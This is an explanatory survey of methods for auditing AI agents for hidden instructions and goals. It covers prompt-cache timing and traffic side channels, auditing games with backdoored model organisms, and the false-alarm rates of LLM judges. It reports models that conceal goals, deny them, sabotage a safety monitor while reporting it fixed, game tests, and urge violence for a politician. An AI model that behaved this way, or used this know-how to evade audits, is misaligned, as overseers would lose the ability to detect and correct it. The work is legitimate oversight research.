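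Timing becomes more useful when a service caches prompts. Before a model writes anything, it computes intermediate values for each token of the prompt. Each token's values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so a service can store them and reuse them for any later prompt that begins the same way, which lets the reply start sooner. In a local test with a Llama 2 model, *InputSnatch* (2024) found that the time saved grew with the length of the cached text.

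System prompts are well suited to caching because they come at the start of every conversation. If a service shares its cache among customers, an auditor can send the service a guess at an agent's system prompt and see whether the reply starts unusually fast.

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers for caching in autumn 2024. They sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, then timed the response to a second prompt that shared the first 95%. They compared 250 such timings with 250 for new prompts, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test with a strict significance threshold of 10⁻⁸. Eight providers cached prompts, and seven of them shared at least one cache among unrelated customers. The signal was strong for prompts longer than about 1,000 tokens and disappeared for very short ones. At least five providers made changes after they were told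 of the results.

*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) found that in late 2025, OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks kept separate caches for customers who connected to them directly. But OpenRouter by default sent its customers' requests through its own account, so each provider treated them all as one customer. As a result, one OpenRouter user's prompts produced cache hits for another at all three providers. This happened in every attempt at Groq and in 4.8% of attempts at OpenAI. Groq's timings were too noisy to pass the 10⁻⁸ threshold, but the hits could be detected without them because its replies included the number of tokens that came from the cache. The sharing stopped when users supplied their own accounts with the providers.

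Fahey suggests that an attacker could use such a cache to reconstruct other companies' system prompts, but did not test this. Gu and colleagues tried to extract prompts token by token and failed. One wrong token ends the match, and one more correct token barely changes the response time. Repeating a measurement is also difficult, because the first attempt puts the attacker's own guess into the cache.

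Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, overcame these problems under controlled conditions by profiling the timing beforehand, repeating their measurements and flushing the cache with irrelevant requests. They recovered system prompts with 89% accuracy, using about 111 queries per token. At that rate, a 25-token prompt takes about 2,800 queries and a 4,000-token prompt takes about 446,000. Gu and colleagues doubt that the attack threatens real services, because it ran without network delays and relied on knowing what kinds of prompts to expect.

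Checking a known text would be much easier than extracting an unknown one. Suppose an operator has published its agent's system prompt, and the agent uses a service whose cache the auditor shares. The auditor could start a conversation with the agent, which would put the real prompt into the cache, and then send the published text to the same service. If the service reports how many tokens were cached, a match over the full length would be strong evidence that the published text is in use. A match that stopped early would show roughly where the two texts diverge.

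Of the four channels, only this one could confirm an instruction's wording, but the match has to start from the first token. An auditor who suspects line 10 of the outdoor shop's prompt can't test it without having lines 1 to 9 exactly right. A hit shows only that somebody recently sent the text, so matching a short or common opening is weak evidence about a particular agent.

Giving every customer a separate cache removes the channel. Gu and colleagues also suggest delaying replies after a hit so that they look like misses, which still saves the provider computing time. For the delay to hide hits, the provider would also have to stop reporting cached tokens. Song and colleagues propose sharing cached text only in blocks of several tokens, so an attacker must guess a whole block at once. If each token has 50 plausible values, a block of four has 6.25 million. This defence is only partial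 because a longer match is also easier to detect.

### Packet sizes and timing

Chatbots usually send a reply piece by piece as the model writes it. Encryption hides the words in each piece but not the length, because it adds a constant amount to the original length. Anyone who can record the traffic, such as an internet provider or the owner of a café's Wi-Fi, can therefore see the size and timing of each piece. *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024) showed that when a service sends one token at a time, these sizes reveal the number of characters in every token.

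In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) used such sequences to recognise a conversation's topic. They sent 28 commercial models 100 wordings of a question about the legality of money laundering, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers on the encrypted traffic. They scored the classifiers by *average precision*, the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic, averaged over a range of flagging thresholds. Average precision exceeded 98% for 17 of the 28 models.

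McDonald and Bar Or also projected how the attack would perform if only one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering. In the projection, the attacker catches 5–20% of those conversations with no false alarms for 17 models. The test was too small to establish this. By the rule of 3, even with no false alarms on all 11,716 unrelated questions, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 3,900. At that rate, and with 20% of the money laundering conversations caught, there would be about 2.6 false alarms for every 0.2 correct detections, so only 7% of the flagged conversations would be about money laundering. They advise caution about the projection.

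Traffic also reflects which model is running and what an agent is doing. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten models on their own hardware. A classifier identified the model with 97.7% accuracy and which of six request types was sent with 76.7% accuracy. It also distinguished two models built on the same 14-billion-parameter base, one of which had further training in scientific reasoning. For teams of agents, it identified which of ten task types they were doing with up to 90.7% accuracy. In each case, the classifier was trained on labelled traffic for every possible answer, which an auditor of someone else's agent seldom has.

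None of these experiments tested for a hidden instruction. Pouryousef and colleagues came closest when they wrapped each request in extra instructions, which reduced the accuracy of model identification from 93.2% to 69.5%. Added text can therefore change the traffic noticeably. An auditor might use such a change as a sign that something is different, but would need reference traffic from the same model on the same hardware.

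Packet sizes can help an auditor when the agent's software runs on the auditor's computer and calls a remote model through connections the auditor can't decrypt. A request much larger than the user's message probably contains added text, and an extra call may be a step that the agent didn't mention. The auditor can't observe these calls if the software runs on the operator's servers. In an ordinary chat, packet sizes add nothing to what the auditor knows about the reply, because the auditor can read it.

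Providers can disguise the traffic in several ways. OpenAI and Microsoft now add text of random length to each piece of a streamed reply. McDonald and Bar Or measured the effect of three defences on GPT-4o mini, which resisted them more than most models:

| Defence | Average precision before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
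| Inserting fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

For most of the other models tested, sending tokens in batches of five removed most of the risk. Batching still leaks some information because, as *NetEcho* (2025) describes, an observer can estimate how many tokens a packet contains from its length and the regular spacing between packets. Adding fake packets, another defence, doubles or triples the traffic. Sending packets of one size at a constant rate gives stronger protection but uses more bandwidth and slows the reply.

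Padding alone is less effective for agents, because their pattern of calls also reveals information about the task. When Pouryousef and colleagues removed every size-based feature from their data, the classifier still identified the agent team's task 54–59% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. To hide the task, an operator would also have to disguise when its agents call the model and how often.

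## Auditing games with goals trained into the model

A covert goal in a model's weights leaves no prompt text for an inverter to reconstruct, so the auditor has to find it in what the model does. Researchers use *auditing games* to test whether auditors can do this. One team gives a model a hidden goal or habit, creating a *model organism*, which is a model with a known hidden property used to test detection methods. A second team, which doesn't know the property, has to identify it with limited time and access to the model.

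The first team knows which goal it trained into the model, so the researchers can score every attempt, which nobody can do in an audit of a commercial agent. The games are easier than real audits in one respect, because in most of them every model has a hidden goal and the auditors know this. The results therefore show how often auditors can identify a hidden goal, but provide little evidence about how often they would wrongly report one in a model that has none.

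### A goal behind harmless habits

Companies train chat assistants partly with a *reward model*, a second model that scores the assistant's answers by imitating people's ratings. The imitation has errors, and an assistant can learn to exploit them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a model the covert goal of producing whatever it had learned that reward models rate highly, whether or not users would want it. In conversation, this goal appears only as scattered habits. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes one of them, recommending bottled water too often. An auditor who notices this habit still has to work out the goal behind it.

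Four teams played the game without knowing the goal. The three that could inspect the model's weights and search its training data found it, but the fourth, which could only send messages and read the replies, did not. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount this result in *AuditBench*, a later and much larger set of games.

One failure is weak evidence that access mattered, because that team may have been unlucky or less skilled. But two other facts suggest that it did. Lamerton and Roger note that directly asking this model about its goal had a 0% success rate under realistic conditions. The model had also learned about reward models' errors from documents in its training data, so a team that could search that data could read the same documents.

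A team can't replay the game once it knows the answer, so Anthropic later gave the same game to an AI agent, which can start afresh each time. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which translate a model's internal activations into something people can read. It won 13% of the time, and often lost because it settled on an early guess and stopped looking. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the win rate rose to 42%. The interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning, so even the 42% rate is weak evidence of what an auditor could infer from outputs alone. Anthropic had also developed the agent on this game, which may have inflated its win rate.

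### Guessing, asking and starting the reply

An auditor without weights or data can read the model's normal answers or ask it outright. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared the two with models that use a secret and deny having it:

- One model has a secret word, such as "gold". It gives hints about the word but never says it.
- Another follows an instruction that arrives in its prompt in Base64, a standard way of writing text as a string of letters and digits. The instruction might be to use as few words as possible. This model is the closest of the three to an agent with a concealed instruction.
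- The last answers as if it knew the user's gender. Asked about iron, for example, the version for women gives the recommended amount for women.

The auditor was a small language model that received one exchange and the type of secret to look for. It had one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction. GPT-4 scored the best of the five from 0 to 100 for similarity in meaning to the real instruction, so the instruction scores are not percentages of correct answers.

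| What the auditor had to go on | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender (chance: 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a standard request | 42.1 | 23.7 | 51.8 |
| Answer to a direct question about the secret | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| The same, plus a reply whose first words the auditor wrote | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| The same, plus a user's message that the model wrote | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

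The 42.1% for standard requests came from asking for hints, which the model was supposed to give, so it doesn't show leakage into unrelated text. The other two models answered everyday questions, such as what makes pizza popular or how to improve one's posture at a desk. One model's hidden instruction affected the style of every answer, which gave the auditor evidence for its guess. The other model's secret was the user's gender, which rarely mattered to the questions, and the auditor did no better than chance. If the 1.8-point advantage were real, the auditor would need a majority vote over about 2,100 separate answers to be right 95% of the time.

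Asking the model directly about its secret made the auditor less successful in the first two settings. A refusal to discuss the secret looks much the same whatever the secret is, while an answer about pizza shows how the instruction affects the model's output.

Auditors got much better results when they wrote the start of the model's reply. If the auditor asks for the secret and begins the model's answer with "My secret is:", the model usually completes the sentence. Having the model write the user's next message also worked, perhaps because training had taught it to keep secrets only in its role as an assistant. Both methods scored above 90% for the instruction and the gender. They did badly on the secret word because training had strongly suppressed that word in English, though asking for it in another language helped.

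Many deployed services allow neither method, so an outside auditor is often limited to the first two rows of the table. The results in those rows probably understate what an auditor could find, since a person or a stronger model could hold a long conversation and compare many answers. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that such a conversation might uncover these secrets.

### Automated investigators

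Sheshadri and colleagues tested longer investigations on 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours and seldom admits to it. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation. Others appear only with certain subjects or users. One model subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests when it discusses policy, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic while treating everyone else normally.

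The investigator is an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 that can hold conversations with the audited model and add text to its system prompt. After writing 25,000 tokens of its own, the investigator submits ten guesses, and it wins if any of them correctly describes the model's real behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

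| Tools the investigator had besides chat | Runs won |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, in batches | 58.0% |
| User's messages that the model writes, in batches | 53.2% |
| Replies whose start the investigator chooses, in batches | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three methods, one input at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
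| Altering the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box, and their advantage comes from running inputs in batches. A helper model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, runs them all and returns the results, so the investigator sees a wide range of behaviour without having to think of the inputs itself. The investigator made little use of methods that take one input at a time. It never tried raw text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it, and when it could choose the start of a reply, it often chose words the audited model would probably have written anyway.

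The tools that read or alter activations mostly failed at a later stage. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that produces only the answers the tests expect. An interpretability tool found internal features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, which is close to the truth, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. Pushing a model towards honesty made the investigation worse, because the model often admitted to faults it didn't have and the investigator then pursued them.

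*Petri*, which Anthropic released in 2025, is itself an automated auditor. It turns short written scenarios into multi-turn conversations with the model under test, and another model scores how concerning or bizarre the transcripts are. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it with its 106 standard scenarios, many of them about high-stakes sabotage, and gave the investigator summaries of the 50 highest-scoring conversations. The summaries helped the investigator identify a model that defers to users even when they are wrong. It succeeded in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without the summaries. But it identified another model's strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60. Investigators that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those that did not, and in half of the runs they tested ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated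 to the planted behaviour.

Results also varied with how the models were trained. Half learned from documents describing the behaviour and half from conversations demonstrating it. The researchers then trained each model not to admit the behaviour, using either a milder or a stronger method. Averaged over all tools, investigators won 51.3% of runs against models trained on documents with the milder concealment training. They won 22.2% against models trained on demonstrations with the stronger concealment training, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points against these models.

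The winning tool, batches of raw text, owes much of its success to this difference. Against the models trained on documents, it succeeded in 86.6% of runs with the milder concealment and 82.6% with the stronger. Raw text prompts a model to continue a document, and these models had been trained on thousands of documents about their own behaviour. A developer planting a covert goal has no reason to train on such documents, since that method makes the goal easiest to find.

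For someone auditing another organisation's agent, 35.5% is the most relevant figure, because the three better tools all require control over the text format, which a finished product rarely offers. Even 35.5% may be too high, since an outsider can't add to the system prompt either. The rules also allowed many guesses. An auditor who gave a regulator ten candidate goals, one of which might be right, would have narrowed the search without proving anything. However, the investigator was Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one would probably win more often.

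### A loyalty with a narrow trigger

Lamerton and Roger built models whose behaviour, unlike most of AuditBench's, does not appear in conversations that an investigator might plausibly start. The models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, are secretly loyal to one politician. If a user expresses extreme views and acting on them would benefit that politician, the model encourages the user to act, even violently. In test conversations that met both conditions, the models did this about 70% of the time. When the user supported a different politician, the models did it at most once in 100 conversations.

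Lamerton and Roger then gave auditors increasing amounts of information. At each level they tried five fixed methods: asking directly, starting the model's reply, starting a supposedly private scratchpad, giving the model raw text to continue, and letting it write both sides of a conversation. Each method produced 30 replies per model.

| Level | What the auditor knows | Replies that revealed the loyalty, by method and model |
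|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | The condition that activates this loyalty, but not the politician | 0% |
| 4 | The politician, but not the condition | 0–17% |
| 5 | Both | 0–33% |

The zeros are based on 150 replies per model at each level, so by the rule of 3 the true rate could still be as high as 2%. The rate was zero at level 3 even though those auditors had been told what activates the loyalty. The condition refers to a politician they could not name, and a user with extreme views about the wrong person gets an ordinary refusal, so the name works as part of the trigger.

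Even at level 4, the best result was 5 revealing replies out of 30, from asking the 7-billion-parameter model directly. Across all five methods, only 3–6% of each model's replies revealed the loyalty. An automated judge flagged candidate replies, and the researchers rejected about a third of them, since models under pressure often invent a loyalty that fits the question. After this check, the untrained models scored zero at every level. An auditor who didn't know the real loyalty could not have made the same check, and would have counted some invented loyalties as findings.

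Petri did no better without the name. The loyal behaviour never appeared in its conversations at levels 1 to 3. At level 5, Petri played the frustrated supporters that the trigger requires. The researchers read 20 transcripts per model and found the behaviour in 40% for the smallest trained model, 50% for the middle one and 40% for the largest.

However, they also found loyal-looking behaviour in 70% of the transcripts for the smallest untrained model, compared with 40% for the trained model of the same size. At that size, such behaviour is about 0.57 times as probable with the loyalty as without it. This makes it slight evidence against the loyalty, though the difference (8 transcripts against 14) could be chance. A small model with weak safety training may help an extremist whoever the extremist supports. An auditor who saw the trained model urge violence for the politician would have found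 something dangerous, but could not have concluded that anyone had made the model loyal.

Comparing results across politicians gives better evidence. When Lamerton and Roger repeated the fixed methods at level 5 on the 7-billion-parameter model, 18% of the replies revealed a loyalty to the correct politician, and 4–8% appeared to reveal a loyalty to each of four others. A general willingness to help extremists can't explain that gap, because it would affect all five names alike.

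An auditor could in principle search for the loyalty this way by trying every plausible politician with every plausible condition. With 100 politicians and 20 conditions, there are 2,000 combinations, and testing each one 20 times would take 40,000 conversations. The auditor would also have to allow for results that arise by chance across so many comparisons. Lamerton and Roger consider an exhaustive search impractical for even a moderately broad list and suggest starting with the most likely candidates.

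All these audits tested for an admission or the behaviour itself, not for the loyalty's slight statistical effect on everyday chat.

### Copies that admit what the original denies

Everyday chat can also reveal a hidden behaviour through subliminal learning, if the auditor trains another model on it. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) tested this on the 14 AuditBench models that had learned from documents and had the milder concealment training. For each model, the researchers collected about 32,000 answers to general requests and trained a copy of the original Llama model, which has no hidden behaviour, to imitate those answers. They then asked the copies questions such as what made them different from other AI assistants.

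The copies admitted to the hidden behaviour far more often than the models they imitated. Under a system prompt that pressed for disclosure, the copies' average admission rate was 65%, compared with 22% for the original models. Under a prompt that only asked for honesty, the rates were 40% and 7%. The figures for the copies use each one's highest rate during training, because some admitted the behaviour early on and hid it more later. Prasanna and colleagues suggest that the copies learned the behaviour faster than they learned to hide it.

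They also gave a language model three random answers and asked it to describe the hidden behaviour, or say that there was none. It identified at least the right topic in 78% of attempts when given a copy's answers, compared with 38% when given the original's.

One of the 14 models becomes increasingly peppy as a conversation goes on. No single answer can show this escalation, and copies of the model were trained only on single answers. Yet the copies described the escalation in over 80% of their answers, compared with 22.5% for the original. In another test, the researchers removed every training answer that showed the hidden behaviour, and the rate at which the copies disclosed it did not fall significantly. Much of the transfer was therefore subliminal, meaning that it came through answers that did not show the behaviour.

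Copies might also confess to behaviours that never existed. To check this, the researchers trained a copy on answers from a model without any planted behaviour and asked it the same questions. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, it made a matching confession at most 1.5% of the time. For the other two, seeking an emotional bond with the user and promoting itself, it did so 16.5% of the time. Even before training, the model sometimes responded to pressure by making up a goal such as keeping users engaged. An auditor should therefore give little weight to a confession of that kind, but a confession to a preference for Russia would be much stronger evidence.

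The method suits an outside auditor because the target receives only normal requests, but it has strict requirements. In the main experiments, the copies learned from the target's 20 most probable tokens at each step. Training on text alone also worked but produced fewer confessions. As in most work on subliminal learning, the copy has to start from the same base model as the target. When Prasanna and colleagues used a smaller Llama model instead, it confessed 18% of the time, less often than the originals. For models with the stronger concealment training, the confession rate rose only from 0.3% to 7%. Those models may have lost the ability to describe their own behaviour, which would leave a copy little to learn about it.

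### Why the results differ so much

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the easier games, in which Anthropic trained three models to sabotage the company's own work but not to conceal it, and mixed them with two harmless models. Petri held about 2,100 conversations with the five models, and a human researcher had two hours to use its reports to sort the saboteurs from the harmless models. The researcher classified all five correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would do this one time in 32.

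When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one saboteur changed the monitor's functions so that they detected nothing, then reported the problem fixed. Another wrote in its visible reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. Even so, only one of the three saboteurs could be identified from Petri's summaries. The individual transcripts had nearly always been scored correctly, but averaging over thousands of conversations hid the incriminating ones. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. An auditor looking for rare misconduct should read the transcripts with the most extreme scores as well as compare averages.

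The choice of reference affected this game too. The two harmless models misbehaved more than the Claude model Anthropic was selling at the time. If the researcher had used that model as the reference, all five models would have looked suspicious.

| Study | When the behaviour appears | What the auditor knew | What the auditor could do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treutlein and colleagues | In much of the model's coding work | Some models might be saboteurs | Chat, read the reasoning | All 5 models sorted correctly |
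| Sheshadri and colleagues | From almost always to rarely | One behaviour is present | Chat, add to the system prompt | 35.5% of runs won |
| Cywiński and colleagues | When the user's gender matters | The secret is the user's gender | Read one standard answer | 51.8%, with chance at 50% |
| Lamerton and Roger | Only for extremists who support one politician | Secret loyalties exist | Fixed questions, start the reply | 0% of replies |
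| Lamerton and Roger | The same | The politician's name | The same | 0–17% of replies |

Much of the variation in investigators' success comes from how broad the trigger is. An investigator who chats with a flattering model sees the flattery at once. The model that praises Anthropic's researchers has a much narrower trigger, and investigators using only chat rarely identified it. Sheshadri and colleagues instead had the model write users' messages in batches. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, because such users had filled its training data, and this gave the investigator a trigger to test. With this tool, investigators succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. An auditor can therefore sometimes get a trigger from the model instead of guessing it, but only where the service lets the model write the user's messages.

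Prior knowledge can make up for a narrow trigger, as the politician's name did to some extent. It helps more when the auditor knows exactly what to look for. Anthropic built another agent that receives a description of a behaviour and designs a test for it. In 88% of runs, the test could distinguish a model with the behaviour from one without it. Most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. By contrast, the agent that had to discover a goal for itself won 13% of its games. The two figures come from different models and tools, so the gap between them is only a rough guide to how much prior knowledge helps.

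Access matters most when the model can hide its behaviour from the auditor. AuditBench's strong results for black-box tools need not contradict the defeat of Marks and colleagues' fourth team, because those tools did best on models that reproduce their training documents when given raw text, which lets auditors read the training data indirectly. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a game in which black-box access was not enough for auditors to find models that deliberately underperform on tests.

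Part of the variation comes from the test models themselves. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) show in *How to Train Your Model Organism* that planting a behaviour often damages a model in other ways. They examined models with a hidden rule for deciding whether to buy a car. The original training had taught these models to answer only "yes" or "no", so they gave no explanation when an auditor asked for the reason behind a decision. The audit failed even though the models were not concealing anything. Damage can also make a model easier to catch, since an auditor may notice that it is odd before finding out why. In AuditBench, a fault in the training data had made some models add an invented user reply to the end of their answers. Sheshadri and colleagues found this in a fifth of the transcripts they sampled, retrained the affected models and ran the experiments again.

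The games also don't test the case that worries researchers most, in which a capable model with a covert goal notices that it is being audited and behaves well until the audit is over. According to Prasanna and colleagues, no existing model organism does this reliably. AuditBench's models deny their behaviour whether or not an auditor is present, because their training rewarded denial, and most of them still show the behaviour in front of the investigator.

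## False alarms when hidden behaviour is rare

Unlike the players in most auditing games, an auditor of deployed agents cannot assume there is anything to find. The auditor may also have only transcripts, with no reference to compare them with. A cheap approach is to ask another language model, the *judge*, whether each answer manipulates the user.

Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, tested how well this works on ten kinds of behaviour that they call hidden intentions, such as promoting a product, pushing a political view, making users feel guilty and being deliberately vague. They had two small open models write answers in which each behaviour appeared only on a certain topic. In one setup, the assistant promoted Mercedes to anyone who asked about cars and answered other questions normally. In another, it refused to discuss pizza. The test set has 4,000 prompts,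 400 for each kind of behaviour, and about half the answers contain the behaviour.

The judges saw one question and answer at a time, under three instructions. Each cell gives the share of innocent answers the judge flagged and the share of hidden intentions it missed.

| Judge | Told which behaviour to look for | Given definitions of all ten | Asked about manipulation in general |
|---|---|---|---|
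| GPT-4.1 | 10% flagged, 12% missed | 29% flagged, 9% missed | 19% flagged, 20% missed |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% flagged, 18% missed | 21% flagged, 18% missed | 10% flagged, 27% missed |
| o3 | 10% flagged, 22% missed | 13% flagged, 33% missed | 3.5% flagged, 52% missed |

The last column is closest to an audit in which nobody knows what the operator wants. There, GPT-5.4 flagged fewer innocent answers than the older GPT-4.1 but missed more hidden intentions. The reasoning model o3, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, missed more than half of the hidden intentions, but Claude Opus 4 flagged 66% of the innocent answers. Srivastav and colleagues conclude that neither newer models nor reasoning closes the gap between a judge that knows what to look for and one that does not. They consider their test a best case for detection because the manipulation is overt and fits into a single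 answer.

### How many flags are right

Half of the answers in the test set contain a hidden intention, but in a real audit the share, or *prevalence*, may be far lower. What an auditor wants to know about a flag is how likely it is to be right. This is the judge's *precision*. If π is the prevalence, TPR the share of hidden intentions that the judge catches and FPR its false-positive rate, then

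precision = TPR × π / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π))

Suppose GPT-4.1 judges 10,000 answers without knowing what to look for, and 1% of them contain a hidden intention. It catches 80 of those 100 answers but also flags 19% of the other 9,900, which is 1,881. Only 80 of its 1,961 flags, or about 4%, are right. If 10% of the answers contained a hidden intention, 32% of its flags would be right. At 1% prevalence, telling the judge which behaviour to look for raises the share of correct flags only to about 8%. For half the flags to be right at that prevalence, a judge that catches 80% of cases could flag no more than 0.8% of innocent answers.

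By this measure, the other two judges look better than Srivastav and colleagues' conclusion suggests. At 1% prevalence, about 7% of GPT-5.4's flags would be right and about 12% of o3's. The researchers compare judges mainly by a score calculated on the balanced test set, where a missed case lowers the score about as much as a false alarm. When hidden behaviour is rare, false alarms far outnumber correct flags, so caution helps a judge more than that score shows. But o3 is so cautious that, with the general instruction, it missed every deliberately vague answer and 86% of the answers that flattered the user's existing beliefs.

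None of these judges is among the strongest models of late 2026. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* tested two somewhat newer judges, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.6 Flash, on a narrower question. They had to say whether an assistant uses a difficulty the customer has mentioned, such as being short of money, to push an option. In one scenario, an airline customer with very little money asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund, and the assistant recommends the voucher because money is tight. The judges were right 62% of the time when separating such replies from ordinary sales talk, compared with 50% for guessing.

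Small models trained for the task reached 83%. The researchers also applied similar detectors to a more natural mix, in which 9.1% of replies exploited the customer's situation. The best detector caught 67% of these replies, and 65% of its flags were correct. If 1% of replies were exploitative and its error rates stayed the same, about 16% of its flags would be correct.

Asking a judge for its opinion may also waste evidence that a base model's probabilities can reveal, as Amram found.

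### Judging the agent instead of the answer

A 4% chance of being right is useless for accusing anyone over a single answer. But an auditor usually wants to know about the agent, and can collect many of its answers and count the flags. If a share h of the answers act on the concealed instruction, the judge flags a share

p₁ = FPR + h × (TPR − FPR)

of all answers. With GPT-4.1's error rates and h = 10%, this is 0.19 + 0.1 × 0.61, or about 25%, compared with 19% for an innocent agent. To tell the two rates apart, the auditor needs roughly

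n = [1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

answers, where p₀ is the innocent flag rate. The constants 1.645 and 0.84 correspond to a test that wrongly accuses 5% of innocent agents and catches 80% of the others. Here n is about 270. In 270 answers, an innocent agent would receive about 51 flags on average and the other agent about 68.

If the agent acts on the instruction in only 1% of its answers, the flag rate rises from 19% to 19.6%, and the auditor needs about 26,000 answers to detect the increase. As a rule, an instruction that takes effect a tenth as often requires about a hundred times as many answers to detect.

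Concealed instructions may be rare across agents as well as within one agent's answers. If one agent in 100 has them, and a test flags 80% of those agents and 5% of the rest, only 14% of the flagged agents will have concealed instructions. The auditor can reduce false alarms by collecting more answers from each agent and raising the threshold for flagging. With about 670 answers per agent instead of 270, the test can still catch 80% of the agents with concealed instructions while flagging only one in 1,000 of the others, and 89% of its flags would then be correct. This method doesn't work for judging a single answer, because the auditor cannot collect more of it.

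Turning the formula for p₁ around gives an estimate of h:

h = (observed flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. If a judge with GPT-4.1's error rates flags 25.1% of an agent's answers, the estimate is 0.061/0.61, or 10%. If it flags 16%, the estimate is −5%, which is impossible. With enough answers, such a result is a sign that the error rates do not apply to this agent. *Catching One in Five* (2026) argues that auditors should correct their reported figures in this way, using the judge's known miss rate. Without the correction, a judge that rarely flags anything makes every agent look clean.

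### The flag rate of an innocent agent

All these calculations assume that the auditor knows how often the judge flags an innocent agent doing the same tasks. The 19% for GPT-4.1 is an average over very different tasks. It flagged 1.5% of innocent answers on the prompts for deliberate vagueness, 32% on those for commercial manipulation, and 33.5% on those for flattering the user's beliefs.

Suppose the auditor uses the 19% average to test an innocent shopping assistant whose answers the judge flags 32% of the time. The judge would flag about 86 of 270 answers, which is above the auditor's threshold of about 62. The auditor would wrongly accuse the assistant almost every time, and collecting more answers would not prevent this.

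Error rates measured on constructed examples may not carry over to real use. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) set thresholds for judges that look for omissions in clinical notes, then applied them to real records. One method's false-alarm rate rose from 2.7% to 22.4% and another's from 6.2% to 44.2%, though some of the records treated as clean may have contained undetected omissions.

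A judge's error rates also differ between agents, according to *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026). A judge may make more mistakes on long or complicated records, and some agents produce more of those than others. The paper cites an analysis of web agents in which three judges recognised 84–88% of successful attempts among the shortest third of records but 18–48% among the longest. In the paper's simulation of four agents, correcting every agent's score with the same pair of error rates never produced the right ranking in 250 runs.

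Their preferred remedy is to have people check a random sample of each agent's records and to use the results to correct the judge's verdicts. In the simulation, this removed nearly all the bias. This works when a person can tell whether an agent completed a task, but a person reading a product recommendation can't tell whether an instruction caused it. Two annotators for *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* judged whether each of 50 sales pushes came from an assistant with a concealed goal, and they were right 56% and 66% of the time.

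The same study shows how much the innocent rate depends on the model. The researchers first recorded which of two options each model recommended by itself, then gave it the goal of selling the other. The table shows how often some of the models pushed the second option with no goal and with a hidden one. The last column gives n from the formula, which is only rough when n is small.

| Model | No goal | Concealed goal | Answers needed |
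|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 18.2% | 40.9% | 20 |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.0% | 16.0% | 270 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 7.9% | 49.4% | 5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.0% | 10.0% | 40 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 1.4% | 1.4% | No number is enough |

An auditor who knows the model and the suspected goal could catch most of these assistants within a few dozen answers. An auditor who doesn't know the model could easily accuse the wrong assistant, because OLMo without a goal pushes the option more often than Qwen3-14B does with a concealed goal. GPT-6.1-sol did not follow the goal, so its answers contain no extra pushes.

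An auditor who counts flags therefore still needs a reference, but only to learn how often innocent answers are flagged. A direct comparison of outputs requires more from the reference. Two harmless prompts that produce different wording may still produce the same flag rate, and if several plausible prompts give different rates, the auditor can use the highest. If the auditor has to estimate the innocent rate from a sample, the number of answers needed rises from 270 to about 570 from each of the two agents. A judge with very few false alarms is harder to calibrate, because measuring a small false-positive rate takes many verified innocent cases, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out. By the rule of 3, showing that a rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 innocent answers with no false alarms.

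### What would an innocent answer look like?

Srivastav and colleagues know which of the model's answers are innocent because they decided when it would misbehave. Nobody has a list of innocent answers for a deployed agent, and the researchers say that how to define manipulation-free behaviour is an open research question.

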